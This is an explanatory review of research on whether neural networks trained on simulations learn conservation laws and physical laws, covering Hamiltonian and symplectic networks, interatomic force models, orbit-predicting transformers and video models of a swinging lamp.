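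Developers of large models have used both augmentation and built-in symmetry. Bouyahia and colleagues point to recent models for protein folding and for predicting the shapes of molecules, whose developers found built-in invariance unnecessary and relied on augmentation. The symmetry in these tasks is known exactly, and a program can rotate every training example to any orientation, so augmentation can easily cover all orientations. Wang describes a case that favors built-in symmetry. γ-World, a video model of multiplayer environments that Liu and colleagues published in 2026, has an architecture that treats the players as interchangeable, and after training with two players it worked with four. A comparison model that learned a separate identity for each player could not accept additional players without retraining.

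## Conserved quantities in simulated physics

Developers can teach a network about rotation by adding rotated copies of training examples, but they have no comparable examples to add for a conservation law. Every trajectory from a good simulator already has constant energy, yet a network trained on such data still gets the energy slightly wrong, as the pendulum example showed. These errors become serious in a rollout, a long prediction made by feeding the network's outputs back in as inputs.

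### How one-step errors accumulate

Take a frictionless mass on a spring, in units where its energy is

E = (q² + p²)/2

with q the position and p the momentum. The point (q, p) moves around a circle. Suppose a network always places the next point 0.1% too far from the center. Each step then multiplies the energy by 1.001², or about 1.002. After 100 steps the energy is 22% too high, after 500 steps it is 2.7 times the correct value, and after 2,000 steps it is 54 times the correct value. If the 0.1% errors pointed outward or inward at random, they would mostly cancel, and the typical energy error after 2,000 steps would be about 9%. The usual test loss averages squared one-step errors, so it is the same in both cases.

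Drift can also cause further drift. The training examples cover a limited range of energies, and a rollout that leaves this range gives the network inputs unlike any it was trained on, so its one-step errors are likely to grow.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, derived a limit on how fast energy errors can grow. Let H(z) be the true energy of state z, F(z) the true rate of change of the state, and e(z) the model's error in predicting that rate. Along the model's path, the energy changes at the rate

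dH/dt = ∇H · (F + e) = ∇H · e

The true motion F drops out because it follows a contour of constant energy, so only the part of the error that crosses the contours matters. If the error never exceeds δ and the path stays in a bounded region, then after time T

|energy error| ≤ T δ max‖∇H‖

The energy error therefore grows at most linearly. In the spring example it grew exponentially because the network's error increased with distance from the center, so no fixed δ applied.

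Errors in the state can grow exponentially even when δ is tiny. In a chaotic system whose errors grow as e^T, an initial error of one millionth reaches size 1 by about T = 14. We cannot expect a long rollout of such a system to match the true positions, so conserved quantities are among the few things left to check.

### Accurate trajectories with fluctuating energy

In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in the same model. They simulated projectiles, pendulums and masses on springs, with up to a million trajectories per system. They trained a diffusion model, which generates data by gradually removing noise, to predict how each state changes in 0.005 seconds. The table compares 200-step rollouts with the true trajectories. Energy fluctuation is the standard deviation of energy within a trajectory.

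| System | Mean squared trajectory error | Energy fluctuation, true | Energy fluctuation, model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projectile | 0.0018 | 0.000015 | 0.11 | 7,500 |
| Pendulum | 0.00034 | 0.00000063 | 0.023 | 36,000 |
| Spring | 0.0064 | 0.0000011 | 0.025 | 23,000 |

The ratios are so large partly because the true fluctuations are almost zero. The projectile and spring data came from exact formulas, and the pendulum data came from a very precise solver. The pendulums' starting energies could range from −9.8 to 4.5, so a fluctuation of 0.023 is less than 0.2% of that range. However, each rollout lasted only one second, about half a swing, which leaves little time for drift.

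These fluctuations remained even though the model received a learned conserved quantity as an input and the program nudged its prediction after each step toward the starting value of a separately learned energy. The learned energy matched the true energy with a correlation of R² ≥ 0.9999, but an R² of 0.9999 still leaves typical errors of 1% of the spread in energies, or about 0.03 for these pendulums if their starting states were uniformly distributed. The fluctuations in the rollouts are about that size, so inaccuracy in the learned energy may explain much of them. The study was a student course project with one random seed per condition, so its exact ratios may not be repeatable.

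### Hamiltonian neural networks

Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, built conservation into the model instead. In Hamiltonian mechanics, a single function H(q, p), usually the total energy, determines the whole motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p

dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

By the chain rule, H itself cannot change:

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0

An ordinary network takes q and p and returns their rates of change directly. A Hamiltonian network returns one number, H, and the program differentiates it to get the rates. The loss compares these rates with those in the data, so training doesn't require the true energy. A numerical solver then turns the rates into a trajectory.

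Greydanus and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the same data. In the table, energy error is the mean squared difference between true and predicted energy during a rollout.

| Task | Test loss, ordinary | Test loss, Hamiltonian | Energy error, ordinary | Energy error, Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0.170 | 0.0004 |
| Simulated pendulum | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.025 |
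| Real pendulum | 0.0022 | 0.0060 | 0.390 | 0.014 |
| Two orbiting bodies | 0.000030 | 0.0000028 | 0.063 | 0.00004 |
| Pendulum from images | 0.017 | 0.018 | 0.0093 | 0.00015 |

For the spring, the Hamiltonian and ordinary networks had almost the same test loss, but the ordinary network's energy error was more than 400 times larger. The difference in energy error was much smaller for the simulated pendulum. The real pendulum had a little friction, which a Hamiltonian network cannot represent, and the Hamiltonian network's test loss there was nearly three times the ordinary network's.

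The network conserves the function it has learned, Ĥ, which may differ from the true energy H. Training makes the slopes of the two functions similar, but Gruver and colleagues point out that small differences in slope can add up to a large difference in value. If the slopes differ by 0.01 over a distance of 100, the functions can differ by 1. H can then change by 1 during a rollout that keeps Ĥ exactly constant.

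### Where the benefit came from

Hamiltonian networks usually make better predictions than neural ODEs, which output a rate of change without enforcing any conservation law. Most researchers attributed this advantage to energy conservation. Gruver and colleagues tested that explanation by separating the assumptions that a Hamiltonian network combines. They used simulated pendulums, some with several links, and rollouts 20 times as long as those in training.

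Hamiltonian networks and neural ODEs had the same relationship between energy error and trajectory error, so a Hamiltonian network conserved the true energy no better than a neural ODE with equally accurate trajectories. Adding a penalty that pushed a neural ODE toward Hamiltonian structure made violations of that structure very small, but did not consistently improve predictions on long rollouts.

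A much simpler change did help. Gruver and colleagues gave the neural ODE the equation dq/dt = v and let it learn only the acceleration. The equation states that velocity is the rate of change of position, which holds for every mechanical system, with or without friction. This "second-order" structure removed most of the difference between the two kinds of network. The remaining difference appeared in systems described by angles, where the energy is a much simpler function than the acceleration and so is easier to learn.

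The second-order network also matched a more complex Hamiltonian model on pendulums with drag. On simulated walking robots, which gain and lose energy through motors and contact with the ground, second-order networks performed best, followed by plain neural ODEs and then Hamiltonian networks. An architecture that enforces an invariant usually encodes other knowledge too, so a comparison with an unstructured network cannot show which part helped.

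### Five models of three-body gravity

Gruver and colleagues left open whether conservation matters in much longer rollouts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, ran simulations of three bodies attracting one another for 2,000 steps, 100 times the training horizon. They compared five models with about 139,000 parameters each, all trained to predict one step:

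- an unstructured network that predicts the next state;
- the same network with a penalty of weight 1 on changes in the true energy;
- the same network with a penalty of weight 100;
- a neural ODE;
- a Hamiltonian network with a symplectic integrator.

A symplectic integrator is a numerical method that preserves the geometry of Hamiltonian motion. The simplest integrator, Euler's method, moves the state in a straight line at its present rate of change. With a time step of 0.1, this multiplies the energy of the spring above by 1.01 at every step, so the energy is 21,000 times too large after 1,000 steps. The leapfrog method, which is symplectic, updates the momentum by half a step, then the position by a full step, then the momentum by another half step. On the same spring it exactly conserves a slightly different quantity,

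p² + (1 − h²/4) q²

where h is the time step. With h = 0.1, the true energy therefore never moves more than about 0.25% from its starting value, however long the simulation runs. For other systems the guarantee is approximate and needs some conditions, such as a small time step. It also applies to the learned energy and not the true one.

The table gives the median change in true energy as a multiple of the starting energy, so 1 means a change of 100%. The last column shows how many of the 192 rollouts had numbers that overflowed or became undefined.

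| Model | 100 steps | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | Failed rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 2.6 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 61 |
| Energy penalty, weight 1 | 3.3 | over 10,000 | over 10,000 | 123 |
| Energy penalty, weight 100 | 0.011 | 0.33 | 115 to over 10,000 | 0 |
| Neural ODE | 0.08 | 300 to 4,000 | over 10,000 | 0 |
| Symplectic | 0.40 | 2.7 | 7.1 | 0 |

Only the symplectic model stayed below 10,000 in every rollout, but it still conserved energy poorly, with an error of 710%. Its squared trajectory error at 2,000 steps was 10 to 14 times the variance of the true motion. Training on short rollouts instead of single steps reduced the drift, from 4.4 to 1.9 in a version of the model described below.

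The model with the heavy penalty was the best of the five through 500 steps. By 1,000 steps its average drift was 56, and it kept growing. Hansen, Maddix and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Physical Models that Can Respect Conservation Laws*, explain why a penalty leaves some violation: training minimizes the sum of penalty and prediction error, which is rarely smallest where the violation is zero. For instance, if imperfect data favor a value of 1 and the law requires 0, minimizing

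(x − 1)² + 100x²

gives x = 1/101, or about 0.01. An error that small hardly matters in one step, but it can accumulate over thousands.

This comparison does not fully address Gruver and colleagues' argument. The symplectic model also separates kinetic from potential energy, so changes in position depend only on momentum. None of the other four models was a second-order neural ODE. Wang and colleagues ran a smaller but more informative experiment, fitting linear models to the forces in systems of coupled springs. One version required the forces to come from an energy function, and the other allowed any linear force. Both learned forces, so neither had an advantage in second-order structure.

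A model that predicts forces directly, rather than deriving them from an energy function, can add a sideways force. Suppose a mass circles the origin under a spring force, and the model adds a sideways push only 1% as strong, always in the direction of motion. The push adds energy throughout every orbit, so the energy nearly doubles after ten orbits and exceeds 500 times its initial value after 100. No energy function can produce such a force, because a mass that returned to its starting point would have to return to its starting energy.

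Wang and colleagues added small sideways forces to the training data. Without them, both the unrestricted model and the energy-based model kept energy errors at or below 0.002. When the sideways part was 3%, 6% and 10%, the unrestricted model's error rose to 0.35, 0.94 and 4.30, while the energy-based model's stayed near 0.0008. The energy-based model was also better with all three numerical integrators tested. So conservation can help on its own when the errors in a model's forces include a sideways part, even though it contributed little in Gruver and colleagues' tests.

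### Following a reversed force

Wang and colleagues also asked whether conservation helps a model when the law of physics changes. Each model received the strength of gravity, G, as an input. All training examples had positive G, so the bodies attracted each other. At test time G was negative, so they should have repelled each other.

The symplectic model failed at every negative value of G. Its rollouts stayed closer to the attractive motion than to the repulsive one, with an error of about 2.7 times the variance of the correct trajectory. Many energy functions agree for positive G and differ for negative G, and conservation alone cannot identify the correct one. More data of the same kind increased the error, from 0.76 with 32 training trajectories to 2.67 with 512.

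The remedy was to make G a multiplier outside the network:

V(q, G) = G · U(q)

force = −G · ∂U/∂q

The network learns only U, so reversing the sign of G must reverse the force. This factored model followed the repulsive motion at every strength tested, with errors of 0.03 to 0.18.

Factoring did not make rollouts stable, since a network with factored forces but no conservation also diverged within 2,000 steps. The paper's main table lists that network as following the reversed force, but according to the appendix, this result needs further checks because of the divergence. The evidence that conservation does not produce the correct reversal is stronger than the evidence that factoring works without conservation.

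Training data could replace the factored formula. An unstructured network trained on both attractive and repulsive examples followed the repulsive motion, though it still diverged in long rollouts. A network can therefore learn a changed law from simulated examples, but long-term stability seems to require something more.

A wrong formula is hard to detect from the training data. When the true force depended on G², a model with force proportional to G fitted the examples with positive G almost as well as the correct model, with an error of 0.014 compared with 0.010. For negative G, it wrongly reversed the force, and its error was 0.343, compared with 0.022 for the correct formula. Adding an unrestricted network alongside the correct formula also increased the error on the reversed force, to 0.43, with the extra network accounting for about 42% of the force. Penalizing the network's contribution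 reduced the error to 0.09.

### When soft constraints do better

Hard structure requires knowing what is conserved and in which variables. If the conserved quantity is a known sum, such as total mass, a program can correct the finished prediction. Hansen and colleagues make larger corrections where the model is less certain. Suppose a model predicts masses of 6 and 5 in two regions, with variances of 3 and 1, and the total must be 10. The method removes the excess of 1 in the ratio 3 to 1, which gives 5.25 and 4.75. If the true solution obeys the conservation law, this correction provably never moves the prediction further from the true solution, as measured by a distance that accounts for the model's uncertainty.

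Many models choose their own variables. A video model, for example, may compress each image into a few numbers and predict how those numbers change. Hongbo Wang (2026), in *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?*, studied what happens to conservation in that case. (Hongbo Wang also ran the equivariance experiments described earlier and is not one of the authors of the three-body study.) The paper measures how many steps a model can take before its energy might leave an allowed range. If each step changes the energy by at most δ, then n steps change it by at most nδ, and the guaranteed number of steps is

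n = (allowed energy error − initial error)/δ

rounded down. With an allowed error of 0.5, an initial error of 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the guarantee lasts four steps.

The study compared a plain network, a symplectic network and a "soft" network. The soft network had an extra output, which was trained to stay constant along each trajectory and differ between trajectories. In ordinary position and momentum variables, the symplectic network was clearly better than the plain one. For a planet orbiting a star, the symplectic network guaranteed at least one step in all five runs, while the plain network did so in none.

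When the variables were learned, the symplectic network lost its advantage. Its guarantees were only 3% to 4% longer than the plain network's on a pendulum, and they were shorter on a Duffing oscillator (a mass that can settle in either of two valleys). The soft network's guarantees were about 1.3 times as long as the plain network's on the pendulum and 2.3 times as long on the Duffing oscillator, and it was ahead in seven of eight runs on each. On a simple spring, all the networks were about equal. When the pendulum models received images, the soft network was ahead in eight of ten runs. This comparison excludes up to 2.3% of states because the image decoder was unreliable on them.

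A symplectic network conserves some function of its variables, but in learned variables that function need not be the physical energy. The soft network's extra output can follow the energy more closely because training ties it to real trajectories. None of the networks worked for the orbiting planet in learned variables, because the energy changes too sharply when the planet is near the star. Even the successful guarantees were short; in ordinary variables, the symplectic network's guarantee for the planet lasted between one and six steps, depending on the tolerance.

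A model trained to output a number that stays constant along a trajectory does not always learn the energy. In Bukowski and colleagues' tests on their pendulums and springs, the learned number had almost no correlation with energy (R² below 0.001). Successive states were only 0.005 seconds apart, so nearly any smooth function would change little from one to the next. R² rose to at least 0.996 when training also matched the number to the true energy at the start of each trajectory. Hongbo Wang used the true energy only after training, to fit a curve that converts the learned number into energy. The curve had an R² of about 0.98 on energies not used to fit it.

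### Energies outside the training range

A learned conserved quantity may hold only where the model has training data. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks*, Saltzis and Tefas (2026) trained networks to convert any state on a trajectory, and its time, into numbers that should stay constant along the trajectory. The networks can recover the starting state from these numbers, so the researchers measured how much the recovered state varied along a trajectory, as a percentage of the actual motion. A perfect network would score 0%, and one that ignored time would score 100%. The table gives the range of medians over three seeds. The Hénon–Heiles system is a simplified model of a star moving in a galaxy, and some of its trajectories are chaotic.

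| System | Training trajectories | New trajectories, same energies | New trajectories, higher energies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 2.4–2.7% | 2.3–3.0% | 3.6–4.9% |
| Pendulum | 3.8–7.0% | 3.8–6.5% | 20–22% |
| Hénon–Heiles | 6.7–12% | 9.1–14% | 29–31% |

The learned quantities held well for new trajectories at familiar energies. At higher energies they became somewhat worse for the spring and much worse for the pendulum and Hénon–Heiles. For the latter two systems, the three seeds still agreed to within 10% at the higher energies, so the failure was fairly consistent across training runs.

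Ordinary Hamiltonian networks also become less accurate at unfamiliar energies. Li, Yang and Allen-Blanchette (2026), in *Improving Hamiltonian Learning Through Local Energy Decomposition*, trained one on pendulums with energies up to 4 and tested it at 6 and 8. Its squared rollout error, relative to the variance of the true motion, was 0.00003 within the training range and 1.3 outside it. Its equations still conserve the learned energy outside that range, but the learned energy is no longer accurate. Two other structure-preserving models had errors of 0.6 and 1.0.

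Li and colleagues reduced the error to about 0.00000003 by specifying part of the energy function in advance. Their model learns kinetic and potential energy separately, and for the pendulum, kinetic energy is set to be proportional to p². This formula remains correct at the fast rotations that come with high energies, whereas an ordinary Hamiltonian network has to extrapolate how energy depends on speed beyond its training data.

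For a chain of masses joined by springs, the model also adds up the energies of small groups of neighbors. A chain with more total energy than any in the training data may still consist mostly of springs stretched by amounts seen in training. At energies outside the training range, the model's error was 0.065, compared with 1.8 for the ordinary Hamiltonian network. In tests within the training range, removing either the separation of energies or the restriction to neighbors raised the error by a factor of about eight or more. As in Gruver and colleagues' experiments, detailed knowledge of the form of the equations helped more than conservation alone.

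### Forces between atoms

Chemists and materials scientists simulate molecules and materials by computing the force on every atom, moving each atom a very short distance, and repeating this, often millions of times. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but are far too slow for that many steps, so researchers use them to produce training data for a neural network.

In these data the forces come from an energy function:

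F = −∇E

A network can satisfy this by predicting E and differentiating it. It can also predict the forces directly, which is faster because it avoids the differentiation. The training forces are conservative in both cases, but errors in directly predicted forces can include a sideways part like the one in the spring example. The simulated material may then heat up or cool down for no physical reason.

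In *The Dark Side of the Forces* (2024), Filippo Bigi, Marcel Langer and Michele Ceriotti found that direct models could make simulations unstable. The models also caused problems in searches for the most stable arrangement of atoms, because without an energy function it is unclear what the search is minimizing. They concluded that networks learn energy conservation from data much less easily than rotational symmetry, and that violations are also harder to monitor and correct. For rotation, a program can average predictions over many orientations, as in the previous section, but no equally simple average turns arbitrary forces into conservative ones. Bigi and his colleagues recommended using direct forces for speed together with a conservative model that corrects them.

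*Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction* (2025), by Xiang Fu and colleagues, proposed checking whether a model conserves energy in a simulation. Among models that passed, lower test error was a better sign that the model would predict physical properties accurately. They first trained their own network to predict forces directly, which takes less compute, and then switched to computing them from its predicted energy.

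Orb-v3, a family of models released in 2025, has both direct and conservative versions. Its developers disagreed that conservation is always necessary, reporting that direct models can accurately predict material properties, including some that depend on fine details of the energy function. These results don't rule out drift in a long simulation of an isolated system, where nothing removes excess heat. Many other simulations use a thermostat, an algorithm that holds the temperature steady. It can hide moderate drift, although a strong thermostat also distorts how the atoms move.

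## Whether models trained on simulations learn the underlying law

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, which predicted the planets' positions very well. Newton later found the law of gravity, from which the ellipses follow. The two give practically the same predictions for an undisturbed planet, but only Newton's law covers a falling apple or a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway around its orbit. A neural network trained on simulated orbits could learn something like either one. The training data obey Newton's law in both cases, and a low error on more orbits of the same kind doesn't show which one the network learned.

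To test whether a model has learned the law or only a pattern that fits the training data, researchers need a case where the two lead to different answers. They can change something the law depends on, as in the previous section's reversed-gravity experiment. They can also give the model a new task whose answers depend on the same masses, positions and velocities, and see how the model extrapolates from a few examples.

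### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turned the new-task test into a general procedure called the inductive bias probe. A learning algorithm's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some functions rather than others when many fit the data. If a model has learned a law, its extrapolations from a small dataset should depend only on the quantities in that law, which together make up the state.

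One of their examples is a counter that moves along a row of five squares, starting at the left end. The model sees only lists of moves: right, left or stay. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end on the second square, so they lead to the same state. The probe has four steps:

1. Assign a random output, 0 or 1, to each square.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 lists of moves, each labeled with the output of the square where it ends.
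3. Record the copy's predictions for other lists.
4. Repeat this for 100 random datasets and compare the predictions.

Two numbers summarize the results:

R = P(same prediction | same state)

D = 1 − P(same prediction | different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both R and D so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A model that always predicts 0 scores perfectly on R but fails on D.

They trained five architectures to predict the next move. With five squares, every model's top prediction was always a legal move, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for R and 0.68 for D on the probe. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running memory, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In the board game Othello, where the state is the whole board, the transformer's top prediction was legal 99.9% of the time, but its probe scores were 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer not trained on any games scored 0.71 and 0.84.

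The Othello models seem to have learned just enough about the board to predict legal moves, which is all that training rewarded. Different boards can allow the same moves, and the transformer was less likely to distinguish such boards (D = 0.46) than boards with different legal moves (D = 0.63). When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one.

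A model with a low score can still have learned something useful. In judging which color had more tiles, the pretrained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy and the untrained one 75.4%.

### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

For the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes the planets stay where they are.

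The probe fine-tuned 100 copies of the model on small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the Newtonian state. The copies often made similar predictions for orbits with very different states and different predictions for orbits with similar states.

They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which according to Newton is

F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance and G is a constant. To see what law the predictions implied, they used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and none resembled Newton's. A simple comparison model, which received the true state and looked up the two most similar examples, led to the correct law in all five samples. The force labels and the search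 program were therefore good enough to recover the law.

That comparison model had the advantage of receiving the masses directly. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit, so no model could infer it from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labeled forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Since the masses in a system never change, a model given those labels only has to work out how force depends on distance. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where each body's mass affects the motion. The probe result was nearly identical, and the search program found F ∝ m₁e⁻ʳ.

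### Kepler's method or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, investigated why the transformer had failed and changed three things about the training.

Liu and colleagues first changed how the coordinates were represented. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by its own list of learned numbers, as language models do with words. Before training, the lists for neighboring bins are no more alike than those for distant bins. Liu and colleagues examined the published model and found that the best linear readout of a bin's position from its list had an R² of only 0.86. A force that depends on 1/r² is hard to compute without accurate distances, so they gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

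Ordinary numbers make rollouts less stable, because nothing moves a slightly wrong output back to a permitted value. In some rollouts the planet fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues countered this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, while leaving the correct answer unchanged:

loss = Σ ‖r_{i+1} − f(r_i + σε_i, ..., r_0 + σε_0)‖²

Here r_i is the position at step i, each ε is random noise and σ sets the size of the noise. The network learns to predict from slightly wrong histories, like those it gets in a rollout. With a suitable σ, continuous coordinates gave more accurate rollouts than bins at every dataset size. Without noise, they gave less accurate rollouts than bins on large datasets, which may be why Vafa and colleagues preferred bins.

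The remaining change was to the attention window, the number of past positions that the network can use. For a short time step h, Newton's law gives

r(t+h) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t−h) + h²a

a = −GM r(t)/|r(t)|³

where M is the sun's mass. The terms 2r(t) − r(t−h) continue the motion in a straight line, and the last term bends it toward the sun. A network that sees only the last two positions has to compute something equivalent to this acceleration if it is to predict accurately.

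A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. With the sun at a known focus, the ellipse has only three unknowns (size, elongation and orientation), and 100 positions determine them well even if each is noisy. The two-position method is much more sensitive to noise. Independent errors of size σ in r(t) and r(t−h) produce an error of √5 σ, or about 2.2σ, in the straight-line part. With σ = 0.1 that error is 0.22, whereas in these simulations (h = 0.2, GM = 1) gravity moves a planet at distance 1 by only about 0.04 per step. Training favors the method that predicts best, which with a long window is fitting the ellipse.

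Liu and colleagues tested this explanation by measuring how well a linear readout of each network's internal activity could recover the force and the ellipse's parameters.

| Past positions available | Force (R²) | Ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks with long windows also predicted more accurately, so a developer who chose between these networks by their error on ordinary orbits would reject the one that encodes the force best.

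All the networks trained on orbits that obeyed the same law, so the data did not determine which method they learned. The short window adds a constraint that the data do not impose, that the next position depends only on the present position and velocity. This constraint resembles the equation dq/dt = v that Gruver and colleagues built into their networks.

The result has important limits. Every simulated sun had the same mass, whereas the suns in Vafa and colleagues' data varied tenfold. If the mass is unknown, two positions are not enough to predict a third, so a longer window is needed even with the correct law. A linear readout can also find a quantity in the network's activity that the network may not use, and Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their networks. They speculate that the force-based network would do better on unfamiliar motion, but did not test this.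 One possible test is to give a planet a sudden push. The force-based method would need only two positions recorded after the push, while an ellipse fitted to positions from before and after it would be wrong.

### Video models that imitate the nearest example

Video generators have a harder task because they must work out positions and velocities from pixels. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models on a two-dimensional simulator in which objects move and collide according to classical mechanics. The models received the opening frames and generated the rest. Since a simulator can produce unlimited videos with known correct answers, the group could train larger models on more data and measure the effect on errors.

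Kang and colleagues found that the models generalized perfectly to new videos from the training distribution and improved measurably with scale on new combinations of familiar elements. The models failed out of distribution, and the researchers concluded that scale alone would not be enough for such models to learn the laws of physics.

Further experiments suggested that the models imitated the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. Closeness depended mostly on color, then on size, then on velocity, and least on shape. If every red object in the training videos is slow and every blue one is fast, a model that works this way may slow down a fast red object, because color matters more to the match than velocity. The model would then violate the law of inertia, even though that law holds in every training video.

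### A lamp in an earthquake

In November 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, reported much better results for newer models. (This is not the group that decomposed energies into local parts in the previous section.) They simulated a lamp hanging from a ceiling that an earthquake shakes sideways. Its angle θ from the vertical follows

θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″/L) cos θ

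where u is the ceiling's displacement, L the lamp's effective length, ω its natural frequency and ζ its damping, and each prime marks a rate of change.

The group adapted six pretrained image-to-video models, including Wan, HunyuanVideo and SANA-Video, by training only small added modules on 5,206 simulated videos. The loss was the usual one for such models and contained no physics. Each model received the opening frame and the movement of the ceiling, then generated 12 seconds of video in two-second pieces, using each piece as the starting point for the next. Before this training, none of the models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases.

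Overall error is weak evidence of which laws a model follows, because small, simple swings dominate the motion. Li and colleagues therefore tested three properties separately.

| Property | Correct behavior | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Resonance | The lamp swings most when the ceiling shakes near the lamp's natural frequency | 6 of 6 |
| Arc | The lamp rises at both ends of its swing, because a rigid rod keeps it on a circle | 5 of 6 |
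| Softening | Wide swings take longer than narrow ones | 5 of 6 after seeing two seconds of motion |

To pass the arc and softening tests, a model's typical result had to be closer to the true motion than to a simplified physics without that property. The softening test is the most informative. For a swing that reaches an angle θ₀ (in radians), the period is approximately

T ≈ T₀(1 + θ₀²/16)

where T₀ is the period of a very small swing. The exact period at 60° is 7.1% longer than at 10°. The nonlinear effects behind this contributed only 0.74% of the squared displacement in the training videos, and swings beyond 45° appeared in just 1% of the two-second pieces.

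The models might have continued the rhythm of the motion they were given. To check, the group replaced the two seconds of true motion with an artificial swing whose period did not depend on its width. On a scale where 1 is the full softening effect, the replacement reduced the effect by only 0.02 to 0.20.

Li and colleagues also changed the earthquakes six seconds into 24 unfamiliar cases. They halved the shaking, stopped it or switched it to something else, producing 63 edited versions. The training data contained no such changes. Wan accurately followed 60 of the 63 edits, four of the other models followed between 53 and 63, and SANA followed 27.

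Most of the models failed when given only a single starting frame. In HunyuanVideo's output, a lamp released at 60° with no shaking hung motionless at that angle in every trial. When the model was instead given two seconds of true motion ending in the same pose, the lamp swung, and its period lengthened with the width of the swing. The equation of motion needs both a starting position and a starting velocity, and a single frame shows only the position. The lamp always started at rest in the training videos, so the models had to infer that a lamp at an unfamiliar angle was also starting from rest. Only Wan usually did so, producing the longer period for wider swings in three of four random seeds. A researcher who had tested only single frames would have concluded that the other models had not learned the law.

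Wan could also learn a double pendulum and a block that rocks on the floor. Its main failure came when the block hit the floor, where the block's rotation speed dropped by only about 31% of the correct amount. Wan may have learned softening better than impacts because softening affects every swing, while an impact lasts only a moment.

### Why the two video studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every part of their design.

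| | Kang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Trained on the simulated videos | Already trained to generate video, then adapted |
| Training videos | Simple objects that move and collide | One swinging lamp |
| Information at test time | Opening frames | One frame or two seconds of motion, plus the ceiling's movement |
| Unfamiliar cases | Motion outside the training distribution | New earthquakes, lengths, objects, scenes and release angles |

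Earlier training on other video is the most likely explanation. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained two models on the same lamp videos without a pretrained generator. On ordinary validation cases, these models had about half of Wan's error, and both showed the softening after two seconds of true motion. They did much worse on unfamiliar scenes. From a single frame at 45° or 60°, neither kept the lamp's shape. When the scene contained three objects, both merged them into one in the center, where the lamp had been in every training video.

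Varying the lamp's length tests more directly whether a model is imitating its training examples. The training lamps had effective lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 meters, and the group tested lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 meters. A model that copied the closest example would give these lamps the period of a 0.81-meter or 1.51-meter lamp. In all 36 tests, the period of Wan's swings corresponded to a length outside the training range in the correct direction, with a median error of at most 6.3%. The models without pretraining did this in only 14 to 18 of the 36 tests.

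Still, this comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining. The new models had about as many trainable parameters as Wan's added modules, so they were far smaller than Wan as a whole, and Wan's size may have helped it. The lengths were also not very far outside the training range. Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the motion obeys it in new cases, whatever happens inside the model. They did not test whether a model could use the same law for another task, which the orbit transformer had failed to do.

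Other work suggests that fine-tuning on simulations helps most with new combinations. In *PhysResponse*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten video models for scenes with a stated gravity, friction or speed, and found that the gravity implied by the resulting motion was almost unrelated to the gravity requested. They then fine-tuned one model on simulated videos of 16 types of interaction, such as objects sliding into each other. On four types left out of the training, its gravity error fell from 140% to between 40% and 69%. Those four types involved only objects seen in training and gravity within the training range, so they resemble Kang and colleagues' new combinations more than their out-of-distribution cases.

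Developers can also reward a video model for obeying the law. Le, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *What about gravity in video generation?*, penalized changes in acceleration, using the formula

v_{t+1} − 2v_t + v_{t−1} = 0

where v_t is the velocity that a separate program estimates from successive frames. An object that vanishes has no velocity and satisfies this formula perfectly, just as the motionless planet conserves its energy. To prevent this, the group added a term that compares the object's appearance with a simulated video. It reports better motion at heights, speeds and levels of friction outside the training range.

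### When the simulator is wrong

All these experiments test a model against the laws that produced its training data, but a model meant for the real world may learn the simulator's mistakes.

Dudley and Eisenberg (2025), in *Learning From Simulators*, analyze networks that train only on simulations and then make predictions from real observations. The simulator draws parameters θ from a distribution P(θ), runs its equations, and adds noise and other imperfections to produce an input x and a correct answer y. A network that minimizes the squared error over these examples approaches

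f*(x) = E[y | x]

the average answer among simulated cases that look like x. In Bayesian terms, the simulator acts as a prior, a set of beliefs held before seeing the evidence. The network combines those beliefs with each new observation, even though nobody programmed it to do Bayesian statistics.

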